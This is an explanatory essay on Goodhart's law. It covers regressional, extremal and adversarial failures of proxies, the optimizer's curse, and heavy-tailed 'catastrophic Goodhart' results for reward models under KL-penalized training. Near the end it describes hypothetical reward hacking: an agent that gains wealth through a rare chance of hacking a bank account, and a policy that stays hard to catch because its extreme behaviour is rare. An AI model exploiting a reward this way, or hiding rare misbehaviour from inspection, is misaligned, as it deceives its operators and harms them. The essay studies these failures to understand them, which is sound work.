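# Regressional, Extremal and Adversarial Goodhart Effects under Strong Optimization

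## What are the regressional, extremal and adversarial effects?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure to pursue that goal. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, research evaluation and machine learning have since adopted it. The law covers several failures with different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

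Suppose a basketball team must draft one player from a large crowd of strangers and knows only their heights. Tall people play better on average, so the team picks the tallest. The goal, V, is basketball ability, which the team cannot measure directly. The proxy, U, is the ability predicted from height. The error, X = U − V, is the amount by which the prediction exceeds a person's real ability, and it is negative for someone who plays better than their height suggests.

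The team trusts height because somebody noticed that, among people of mostly ordinary size, the taller ones play better. Those people form the reference distribution. Their average ability is the baseline, which is what the team would get on average by picking from them at random. Selection pressure (or optimization pressure) is how strongly the team favours high scores, in this case height. Picking the taller of two strangers applies very little selection pressure, while picking the tallest person in the country applies a great deal.

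### Goodhart's remark

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for some measure of the money supply as a way to control inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on an anonymous blog that appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, each country tended to choose the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, with some limited evidence behind it and no deeper analysis. Decades later, according to Radix UK's *Big data*, he told an interviewer that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech"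 than for hundreds of academic articles.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind were statistically significant but depended heavily on the institutions in force when economists collected the data. In the draft's terms, the relationship held in the reference distribution, and controlling the economy moved it out of that distribution.

Strathern (1997) later gave the law the wording most people now quote, in *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is more general than Goodhart's but vaguer, because it doesn't explain why the measure should fail. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, extends the law to the metrics universities use to judge scientists.

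### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states them more formally. There, a "regulator" wants high V but sees only U. The regulator admits only cases where U is at least a chosen threshold c, and raising c increases the selection pressure.

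The regressional effect occurs whenever the proxy is imperfect. If the proxy U is the goal V plus noise X, a case with a very high score probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X. Selecting for the proxy therefore selects for error too, and the goal falls short of the score. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, but the best player in 2017 was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The pattern still held in May 2026, when a guard won the league's top individual award for the second year running (Sam, 2026, *Shai Gilgeous-Alexander Wins 2025-26 NBA MVP Award*). The two other finalists were both centres, usually the tallest men on a team, so height still matters.

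It is harder to say how much height counts. A widely repeated figure from *Sports Illustrated* gives an American seven-footer between 20 and 40 a 17 percent chance of playing in the NBA, against 0.07 percent for men between 6'6" and 6'8". In *The Air Up There Is Changing*, Gardner (2019) doubts the 17 percent, partly because listed heights usually include shoes. Over roughly a decade, he counted 51 Americans listed at 7'1" or taller who had finished top-division college careers, and only four Americans of that listed height who had entered the NBA, or about 8 percent. College teams had already selected those 51 for skill, so a random man of the same height presumably has a lower chance. Height is a good proxy by any of these figures, but the great majority of the tallest people are not professional players.

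Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. It occurs even when the proxy and the goal have no common scale and only their ranks can be compared. For example, a typical member of the top one percent by height will have less ability than a typical member of the top one percent by ability, and the tallest person will often not be the best player.

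In the extremal effect, a correlation fails at extreme scores because those cases may differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which it was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. He would have struggled at basketball because the rule "taller is better" stops applying well before 8'11", not because he happened to have less talent than his height predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures either to a fitted relationship that was too simple or to a real change in the process that generates the cases.

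Garrabrant also gives a mathematical picture of the extremal effect. Let the proxy U and the goal V follow a bivariate normal distribution with a positive correlation, but suppose that no point can lie outside a large circle around the centre. Draw many points and keep the one with the highest U. For example, let both variables have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5. With few draws, the average V rises by about 0.8 for each unit of U. At a U of about 3.7, roughly the best of ten thousand draws, the average V is near its peak of 2.7. With more draws, U approaches its maximum of 5, and the circle forces V back towards 0. Since 0 is also the average V of a point picked at random, an unlimited search does no better on the goal than random picking, despite a much higher U. The stage where further gains in the proxy lower the goal is usually called overoptimization.

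A team that checked the correlation in this example on a thousand ordinary points would very probably find nothing wrong, because the circle cuts off only a few points in every ten thousand. Without the circle, the distribution is a plain bivariate normal, and V keeps rising with U without limit, though it always lags behind. Garrabrant uses this case to separate the two effects, since the regressional effect remains in it and the extremal effect does not.

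The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goal, W. The agent learns that the team selects on U and arranges for high U to coincide with high W. If W and V compete for the same resources, the high U scores that used to go with high V now go with high W instead. In Garrabrant's example, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

In 2019 the NBA began requiring team doctors to certify every player's height without shoes. According to *The NBA will get to the bottom of how tall its players are* (2019), exaggerated heights were common in high school and college basketball, where players wanted to appeal to scouts. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The NBA wants to know the real heights of its players* (2019) gives examples from the NBA. J. J. Barea, long listed at six feet, measured 5'10" in his socks. Donovan Mitchell, listed at 6'3", had measured 6'3" in shoes and 6'1¼" without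 them, so his extra height came from a lax standard, not a lie. Georges Niang joked that a player loses money without the extra inches.

Some stars understated their height. Kevin Durant preferred to be listed at 6'9" because that was the ideal size for a small forward, and anyone taller risked being moved to another position. If every player added two inches, the ranking would not change and the team would lose nothing. But the team is harmed when the error varies from player to player, depending on what each one wants.

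Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes agents who game a metric for reasons the regulator overlooked and agents who game it because of incentives the regulator created. They give a small model of the first case and link it to Campbell's law, an older, similar law. The standard example of the second is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, studies prediction models fitted to clean data whose inputs people later manipulate at a known cost. The problem is hard to spot in advance because the clean data contain no trace of manipulation, since nobody yet had a reason to manipulate anything.

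The causal effect arises when someone acts on the proxy directly without the intended effect on the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up basketball. Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the draft example. A teacher who raises the grades in the register likewise does not improve anyone's learning. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the effect can occur even when the proxy starts out accurate. A developer with a perfectly good map of wind speeds can make it inaccurate by building many windmills, which slow the wind. Garrabrant's test for the causal effect is that it disappears when one only chooses among existing cases by their scores, without changing them. The searches that follow mostly do this, so the rest of the discussion covers only the regressional, extremal and adversarial effects.

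The three effects overlap, because "regressional" and "extremal" describe what happens to a statistical relationship, while "adversarial" describes who caused it. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an adversary may work by creating an extremal effect or by worsening the regressional one. Garrabrant had already noted that an adversary can more easily tamper with a few extreme cases than with all of them. Even without an adversary, it can be hard to tell a regressional effect from an extremal one. Gardner quotes a spinal surgeon, Robert Bray, who says that some very tall players have the talent but that their bodies do not last through college. A seven-footer who disappoints may be an ordinary athlete whose height made him look more promising than he was, or he may have reached the size at which bodies start to fail, and we can't tell which from the disappointment alone.

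### Independence and a few other tools

Much of what follows depends on the difference between an error X that is independent of the goal V and one that is only uncorrelated with it. If X is independent of V, knowing V gives no information about X, so weak and strong players have the same distribution of errors. If X is only uncorrelated with V, it has no overall linear tendency to rise or fall with V. Independent variables with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

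| Type | Goal V | Error X | Proxy U = V + X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +5 | 3 |
| B | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation between goal and error is zero, because V averages zero and the products of V and X (−10, +10, 0 and 0) sum to zero. The proxy has a positive correlation with the goal, about 0.28. Yet type A, the worst player of the four, has the highest score, so a team that searches hard enough will always choose him.

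If the same errors are instead assigned at random, so that every type has an equal chance of each one, the highest possible score becomes 7, and only a type D player with the +5 error can reach it. The team then gets the best player but overestimates him by five points, which is the regressional effect on its own. The two versions have the same goals, the same set of errors and the same zero correlation, and they differ only in whether the error is independent.

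Best-of-n and KL divergence are two common ways to set and measure selection pressure. Best-of-n draws n candidates from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. Garrabrant's search inside the circle was an example. KL divergence measures how far the optimized distribution has moved from the reference distribution. It is the average, over the optimized distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection has multiplied each case's probability. It is zero without selection, and for best-of-n without tied scores it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

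In AI, the proxy is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The developers then select answers that the reward model scores highly, or train the AI system to produce them. V is how good an answer really is, U is the reward model's score, and the reference distribution is the spread of answers the system gave before any optimization. Best-of-n means generating n answers to a question and returning the one with the highest score.

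### Why the distinction matters

Garrabrant calls the regressional effect "by far the most benign" of the four. When it acts alone, he says, one should still choose the option with the largest proxy value, because it will be better in expectation than the others even though its score will be too high. For the extremal effect, he advises choosing an option with a high score that is still within the region where somebody checked the proxy. Against adversaries, he suggests little besides secrecy. His one other suggestion is to optimize a very simple proxy very hard, which he says is not a good plan.

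Taking the highest score is therefore safe only for someone who knows which effect is at work, and the evidence for that usually comes from ordinary cases. Researchers have begun to look for formal criteria, and *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) refers to several attempts to separate the cases where optimizing a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm. But evidence from ordinary cases may not apply to extreme ones. For example, a basketball team might find that its errors are independent of ability among people of normal height, then draft the tallest person it can find. The errors may depend on ability at that height, and if they do, it is unclear whether the regressional effect is still distinct from the other two.

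## What does selecting on pure noise do to the goal?

Suppose the basketball team's errors are independent of ability at every height, including seven feet. The error is then pure noise, and we can calculate exactly how a harder search affects the goal.

Let V and X be independent and have normal distributions, each with an average of zero, so that the baseline is zero too. A player scores U = u. He could have any ability v, as long as his error made up the difference, u − v. The relative likelihood of each v is therefore

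exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X)).

The first factor is largest at v = 0, because most people are near the average. The second is largest at v = u, because small errors are more common than large ones. Multiplying the two and collecting the terms in v gives another normal curve, with its centre between 0 and u:

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The expected goal is a fixed fraction of the score, equal to the goal's share of the score's variance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) interpret this as selection pressure being split between raising the goal and picking out noise, in proportion to their variances. They also show that the formula holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, provided the goal V is normal and the noise stays within a very narrow range.

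If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. The table gives the averages for a best-of-n search.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's score U | Winner's goal V | Highest V among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search goes from a thousand candidates to a million, the shortfall between score and goal grows from 2.3 to 3.4, but the goal grows by the same amount. The last column gives the higher values a team would reach if it could see ability directly. Selecting on the noisy score reaches about 71 percent of those values, however many candidates the team searches, which matches the 0.71 correlation between U and V.

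### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same shortfall in business planning, where someone chooses among several projects. A $50,000 study gives an estimate of each project's value, and the true value is what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for that project, a person who always picks the project with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

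When three projects have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten projects the figure is 1.54, and the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty.

Equal true values are the worst case, because the choice then depends on the errors alone. When Smith and Winkler moved the three values apart, the disappointment faded, but more slowly than they first reported. With one standard deviation between neighbouring projects, the 2006 paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader traced the figures to an error in the simulation. In that example, the chooser overestimates the chosen project by that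 much on average, despite picking the best one 73 percent of the time.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative if the estimates are unbiased. Let a be the option with the highest score U, and b the option with the highest true value V. The disappointment is the winner's error, U(a) − V(a). This is at least U(a) − V(b), because no option has a higher value than b. That in turn is at least U(b) − V(b), because no option has a higher score than a. Since U(b) − V(b) is the error on option b, it averages zero when the estimates are unbiased, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent across options.

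The curse affects the forecast more than the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes this point about plans with several stages. A planner who assumes he will take the better-looking option at every later stage, and values each option at its estimate, will overestimate the value of the whole plan, even though each choice may be the best he could make with his information. A commenter compares this to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the firm with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

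### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before using the estimates, the chooser specifies how widely the true values are likely to vary (the prior) and how large the errors are likely to be, then ranks the options by their expected true value given the estimates. With normal distributions, this gives the regression identity again, and a score of 4.6 becomes an expected ability of 2.3. If average ability isn't zero, the chooser shrinks the score's distance from the average by the same fraction.

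An unbiased score equals a player's ability on average over all the scores that player might have received. When it drafts, the team knows the score but not the ability, so it needs the average ability of all the players who might have received that score. The corrected figure is that average, so a team that relies on it has no reason to expect disappointment, no matter how many candidates it searched.

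When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them by the same fraction, so their ranking doesn't change. The team still drafts the same player but expects less of him. This is why Garrabrant can recommend taking the highest score when only the regressional effect is present.

Unequal noise can change which player a team should pick. Suppose scouts watched one player for a full season, so the error in his score has a variance of 1, and saw another in a single workout, so the error in his score has a variance of 3. Ability has a variance of 1 as before. If the first player scores 3 and the second scores 4, their expected abilities are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the team should take the first player despite his lower score.

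A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box reads 50 and is exact. The labels on the other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

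It gets worse if nobody recorded which scores are the noisy ones. If half of the players have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, expected ability is about 0.78 for a player who scores 2 but about 0.43 for a player who scores 4, because 99 percent of the players who score 4 come from the badly measured half. Above that score, expected ability slowly rises again. The error is still independent of ability, since the quality of the scouting doesn't depend on how good the player is, so the goal can fall as the score rises even when the error is pure noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the goal must rise with the proxy if the regressional effect acts alone, but they derive this for noise that is normal or very small, and they leave open that other noise might behave differently.

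*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, describes the regressional effect as the easiest of the four to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes!" That works if you know how widely the goal and the error vary, but Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. If the team believes that its error variance is 0.5 when it is really 1, it will expect an ability of 3.1 from a player who scores 4.6, instead of 2.3. It will still draft the right player if all the scores are equally noisy, but if some are noisier than others, the same kind of mistake can lead it to the wrong one.

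One answer is to estimate the prior from many similar cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments, treating the true effects as draws from a common distribution and giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a simpler method that needs no prior, which is to choose with one proxy and then evaluate the choice with a second proxy whose error is independent. A team that drafts a player on a first score of 4.6 and then tests the player again will on average see about 2.3. Machine learning researchers do the same when they hold out test data.

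### A floor under the goal

Pure noise can make the goal fall from its peak, but it cannot push the goal below the baseline as long as the selection rule never favours a lower score over a higher one.

To prove this, we can describe a selection rule by a weight w(U), the factor by which the rule multiplies the probability of a case with score U. We assume w is never negative and never falls as U rises. After selection, the average goal is E[V·w(U)] / E[w(U)].

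Players of ability v have average weight h(v) = E[w(v + X)]. Because the error X is independent of ability, a stronger player's scores have the same distribution as a weaker player's, shifted up by the difference in ability. Since w never decreases, the stronger player's average weight is at least as high, so h never decreases.

Now write m for the baseline and consider the product (V − m)·(h(V) − h(m)). A player above the baseline has a weight of at least h(m), so both factors are zero or positive. A player below it has a weight of at most h(m), so both are zero or negative. The product is never negative, and neither is its average. Because V − m averages zero, the h(m) term drops out of that average, which leaves

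E[V·h(V)] ≥ m · E[h(V)].

Dividing by E[h(V)] gives an average goal after selection of at least m.

The argument holds only if the averages exist, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution or a particular size of error. It covers both the unequal noise above and heavy-tailed noise. Heavy-tailed noise can bring the goal all the way back to the baseline, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves, but not below it.

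Independence matters only in the step about h. The earlier example with four types of player lacked independence, and a hard search there ended two points below the baseline because the weight was highest for the weakest players.

The usual ways of selecting all satisfy the condition on w:

- A threshold gives a weight of zero to scores below it and the same positive weight to all scores above it.
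- For best-of-n, the weight is n·F(U)^(n−1), where F(U) is the share of the reference distribution that scores below U. Ben-Haim derives this from the fact that all the other n − 1 candidates must score lower than the winner.
- Developers often train an AI system to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original system. Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal system multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score, proportional to e^(U/β). A smaller penalty makes the exponential steeper.

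The proof doesn't cover a rule that discards the very highest scores, because the weight such a rule gives to scores drops at the top. Garrabrant's advice to stay within the region where somebody checked the proxy is one example, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

Therefore, if the goal averages below the baseline over many ordinary selections, the error is not independent. A single selection can't show this, because with both variances equal to 1, the winner of a best-of-ten search has below-average ability roughly one time in ten by chance, even when the error is independent. An average above the baseline does not show that the error is independent, because many kinds of dependent error can also produce it.

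### Goal and error among the winners

Ability and error can be independent in the reference distribution but negatively related among the selected players, so checking whether error varies with ability in the selected group is not a valid test of independence. Among players with the same score u, V + X = u, so each extra point of ability means one less point of error. Among players who pass a threshold, the weak ones needed a large positive error to get there and the strong ones didn't.

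If both variances equal 1 and many teams each draft the highest scorer among their own 1,000 candidates, the correlation between ability and error among drafted players is about −0.8. This is Berkson's paradox. An analyst with records only of drafted players would conclude that the scoring system overrates weak players, when its errors don't depend on ability. To test for independence, the analyst needs data on undrafted players, or at least a comparison of the drafted players' average ability with the baseline.

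The optimal system under a KL penalty is an exception. Its weight is the product of e^(V/β) for the goal and e^(X/β) for the error, so if goal and error were independent before optimization, they stay independent after it. Each shifts upward in proportion to its variance, so with equal variances half of the gain in the score is still error.

### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

Statisticians already know this arithmetic. Garrabrant lists the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones) as examples of the regressional effect. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong user objects that an effect this ordinary isn't Goodhart's law.

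The objection is that the regressional effect doesn't fit the law's wording. If taller players are better on average, even among the tallest, then height is as good a measure after the team drafts on it as it was before, though still imperfect, so Strathern's version of the law doesn't apply. Neither does Goodhart's own, because the relationship between score and ability still holds at the top. The law could cover the regressional effect if it meant only that optimizing an imperfect proxy often fails to optimize the goal. The post favors a narrower reading, in which the law covers failures beyond the error anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation.

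Manheim replied below the post, pointing to his paper with Garrabrant, which draws a clearer link to the fact that the case scoring highest on one measure often doesn't score highest on a correlated one. He didn't dispute the reading of Strathern and Goodhart. The objector had already conceded that this fact is arguably unintuitive, and that the regressional effect might belong in the law if it meant a larger error than people naively expect.

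The regularity does weaken in one sense. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.33 across the winners of many best-of-1,000 searches, because the winners' scores all lie close together. The objector mentions this narrowing and doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind. It is also fairly harmless, because an extra point of score still predicts half a point more ability on average, which is what the team needs to know when it chooses. For normal noise, then, the objection seems right.

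It is less convincing as a reason to drop the category. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, a goal plus a random discrepancy, and finds "only a very weak Goodhart's law" when the discrepancy is normal. When it instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the paper finds a strong version, in which proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A definition that excluded noise would also exclude this case, where the measure does stop being a good one at the top.

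## Can noise alone make strong optimization useless?

Noise alone can undo the benefit of a harder search, depending on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a clerk occasionally mistypes a player's score, adding anything from a few points to several thousand. He does this to weak players as often as to strong ones, so the error is still independent of ability. A team that compares a few dozen players will rarely encounter such an error, but one that drafts the player with the highest score in the country will almost certainly get someone whose score was inflated by a very large error, and he is probably an ordinary player.

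### Heavy and light tails

The tail of the error X is the probability P(X > x) that it exceeds some large value x. The error is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, this means that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive s. The error is light-tailed if its tail shrinks at least exponentially fast. Normal and exponential errors are both light-tailed, though exponential errors are on the border.

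The chance that an error already above x also exceeds x + 1 depends on the error's distribution. For a standard normal error, it is 14 percent at x = 1 and about 1 percent at x = 4. For an exponential error with P(X > x) = e^(−x), it is 37 percent at every x. For a Pareto error with P(X > x) = 1/x², a standard heavy-tailed case, it rises toward 100 percent as x grows, reaching 83 percent at x = 10 and 98 percent at x = 100.

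*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers tails no heavier than exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. A θ of 2 gives tails like the normal distribution's, a θ of 1 gives exponential tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. Power-law tails such as 1/x² are heavier than any of these.

### An example with two kinds of player

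Let half of all players have ability V = 1 and the other half V = 0, so the baseline is 0.5. The team keeps every player with a score U of at least t. A player with V = 1 needs an error of at least t − 1 to get in, and a player with V = 0 needs an error of at least t. The two groups are equally large, so the share of good players among those the team keeps is

P(V = 1 | U ≥ t) = P(X ≥ t − 1) / (P(X ≥ t − 1) + P(X ≥ t)).

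For Pareto noise and t ≥ 2, this becomes t² / (t² + (t − 1)²). The table compares its values with those for exponential noise of rate 1 and standard normal noise.

| Threshold t | Pareto noise | Exponential noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |

A good player's only advantage is needing one point less luck to reach the same score. With normal noise, an extra point of luck becomes extremely rare at high scores, so the advantage becomes decisive. With exponential noise, the advantage stays the same size, so the share of good players selected doesn't change however high the team sets the cutoff. With Pareto noise, the advantage fades as the cutoff rises, and the share of good players falls back toward 0.5.

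The Pareto column begins at its peak, a share of 0.80 at t = 2. Pareto errors are never below 1, so a threshold of 1 admits everyone and gives 0.5. The share rises from there to the peak, then falls as the threshold increases further. The team does best by rejecting only three players in eight. If it keeps only roughly the top 1 percent, a threshold of about 10, it loses most of the useful information in the score.

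This is also a counterexample to Garrabrant's advice to take the highest score when the regressional effect acts alone. With Pareto noise, a player who scores 3 has a 77 percent chance of being good, compared with 58 percent for a player who scores 10. The team should take the player who scored 3, even though both scores are equally noisy. A Bayesian who knew the distribution of the noise would make that choice, but one who wrongly assumed normal noise would be almost certain that the player who scored 10 was better.

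The Pareto noise here has infinite variance, but the same failure can occur with finite variance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with power-law noise of finite variance and a high correlation between proxy and goal. As selection strengthens, the average goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the value it has without selection. With exponential noise, it rises to a plateau instead.

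The same paper gives a rough rule for the power-law case, that selection becomes harmful when the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the goal's. A correlation of 0.99 is then too low for selecting fewer than the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends heavily on the goal being bounded. When the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the noise, the harmful range is much further out. For noise 1/256 as large as the goal, the paper calculates it to be around one candidate in four million.

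### One large error or two moderate ones

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of the Pareto result, their Theorem 5. It has four conditions:

- The goal V and the error X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) must tend to 2 as x grows.
- The tail of V is thinner than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must tend to zero for some p greater than 1.

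Then the average of V among cases with U ≥ t tends to the baseline as t grows. The authors call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The sum of two errors can be huge because the first error is huge or because the second is. The limit of 2 in the condition on X₁ + X₂ means that these two cases account for nearly all of the probability of a huge sum, so such a sum almost never comes from two moderately large errors.

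If two Pareto errors add up to 20, the split 19 + 1 is about 146 times as likely as 10 + 10. If two standard normal errors add up to 8, the split 4 + 4 is about nine million times as likely as 8 + 0. For exponential errors, all splits are equally likely.

A score is the sum of ability and error. With normal noise, a very high score usually combines a good deal of both, so selecting for high scores still finds some ability. When the noise is heavy-tailed and ability is lighter-tailed, nearly all of a very high score comes from one very large error, and the ability is ordinary.

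To make this exact, the proof fixes a threshold t and sorts players by ability, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t.

1. Players with ability between −h and h need an error of about t. The tail of X is so flat there that a few points of ability hardly change the chance of getting in, so selection leaves the spread of abilities in this group as it was.
2. Players with ability below −h were rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
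3. Players with ability between h and t − h need a large ability and a large error together, and the subexponential condition makes that combination negligible.
4. Players with ability above t − h can get in almost unaided. Each of them adds roughly t to the total, so they must be rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t if they are not to affect the average. The last of the four conditions ensures this.

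If the goal has the heavier tail, it contributes more to the top scores than the noise does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that when both follow power laws and the noise has the thinner tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores approaches 1. If ability and luck have the same heavy-tailed distribution, players who score u have an average ability of u/2, as they would with two identical normal distributions. But a typical winner's score is about half ability and half luck in the normal case, and almost entirely one or the other in the heavy-tailed case.

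In the favourable case, covered by Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues, the average of V among the selected cases grows without limit. The theorem requires that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average and no upper limit, and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero. The proof compares players below some ability c with players above c + 1. The weaker group needs at least one more point of luck, and at high thresholds that point becomes arbitrarily rare, so among those selected the stronger group comes to outnumber the weaker one by any margin, whatever c is. Exponential noise fails the condition because its ratio stays at 37 percent, which fits the plateau in the table. Light-tailed noise is therefore not quite enough to guarantee this result under unlimited selection on a threshold, since the noise has to be lighter than exponential.

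When the noise is lognormal, another common heavy-tailed distribution, numerical results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggest that a bounded goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. The paper warns that the computation may be unreliable and offers no proof. Even if the second rise is real, the theorems imply that the goal must eventually return to the baseline, because lognormal noise is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail.

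### A huge average score at almost no KL divergence

Developers of AI systems rarely use a threshold alone. They usually train with a KL penalty to keep the system close to the answers on which they fitted the reward model. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the weights e^(U/β) that define the best system have an infinite total for every β, so there is no best system. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the published paper, also explains that the objective has no maximum because a system can raise its score without limit while its penalty shrinks to zero.

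Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, any target M, however large, and any budget ε, however small, there is another distribution with an average above M and a KL divergence below ε from the first.

The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale down everything below t to make room. Scores above t are worth at least t each, so they add at least c to the average. Because the probabilities change by only two factors, the KL divergence has two terms:

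KL = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t) / P(U ≤ t)] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

As t grows, the first term goes to zero, because both 1 − c/t and P(U ≤ t) approach 1. The second term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)) once t exceeds c. For a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this term goes to zero too. For exponential noise of rate 1, the logarithm is about t and the term settles near c, so each extra point of average score requires about one unit of KL. For normal noise, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the KL required per point increases without limit as t grows.

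The figures below come from applying the construction to the earlier example with two kinds of player and Pareto noise. The first row is the original distribution.

| Threshold t | Share above t | Average score U | KL divergence | Average goal V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

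For comparison, best-of-1,000 on the same distribution reaches an average score of about 57 at a KL divergence of 5.9. A KL penalty therefore steers the search towards rare, extreme scores, which raise the average more than a general improvement does and add less KL divergence.

A system like the one in the last row would be hard to catch because it behaves like the original 9,999 times out of 10,000. Someone who looked at a few hundred answers would probably see nothing unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth. Its best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, which would make its balance astronomically large without benefiting its operators.

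Theorem 3 extends the construction from distributions of scores to language models. A language model writes an answer one piece at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a suitable choice of probabilities at each step can produce any reweighting of finished answers. Theorem 2 shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence bounds its average, and the average returns to its starting value as the divergence shrinks to zero. Any gain in a light-tailed goal therefore vanishes with the KL divergence, while a heavy-tailed score can still rise without limit. None of these three theorems requires the goal and the error to be independent.

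The result shows that such systems exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow during training under a fixed penalty, in which case the goal could still improve.

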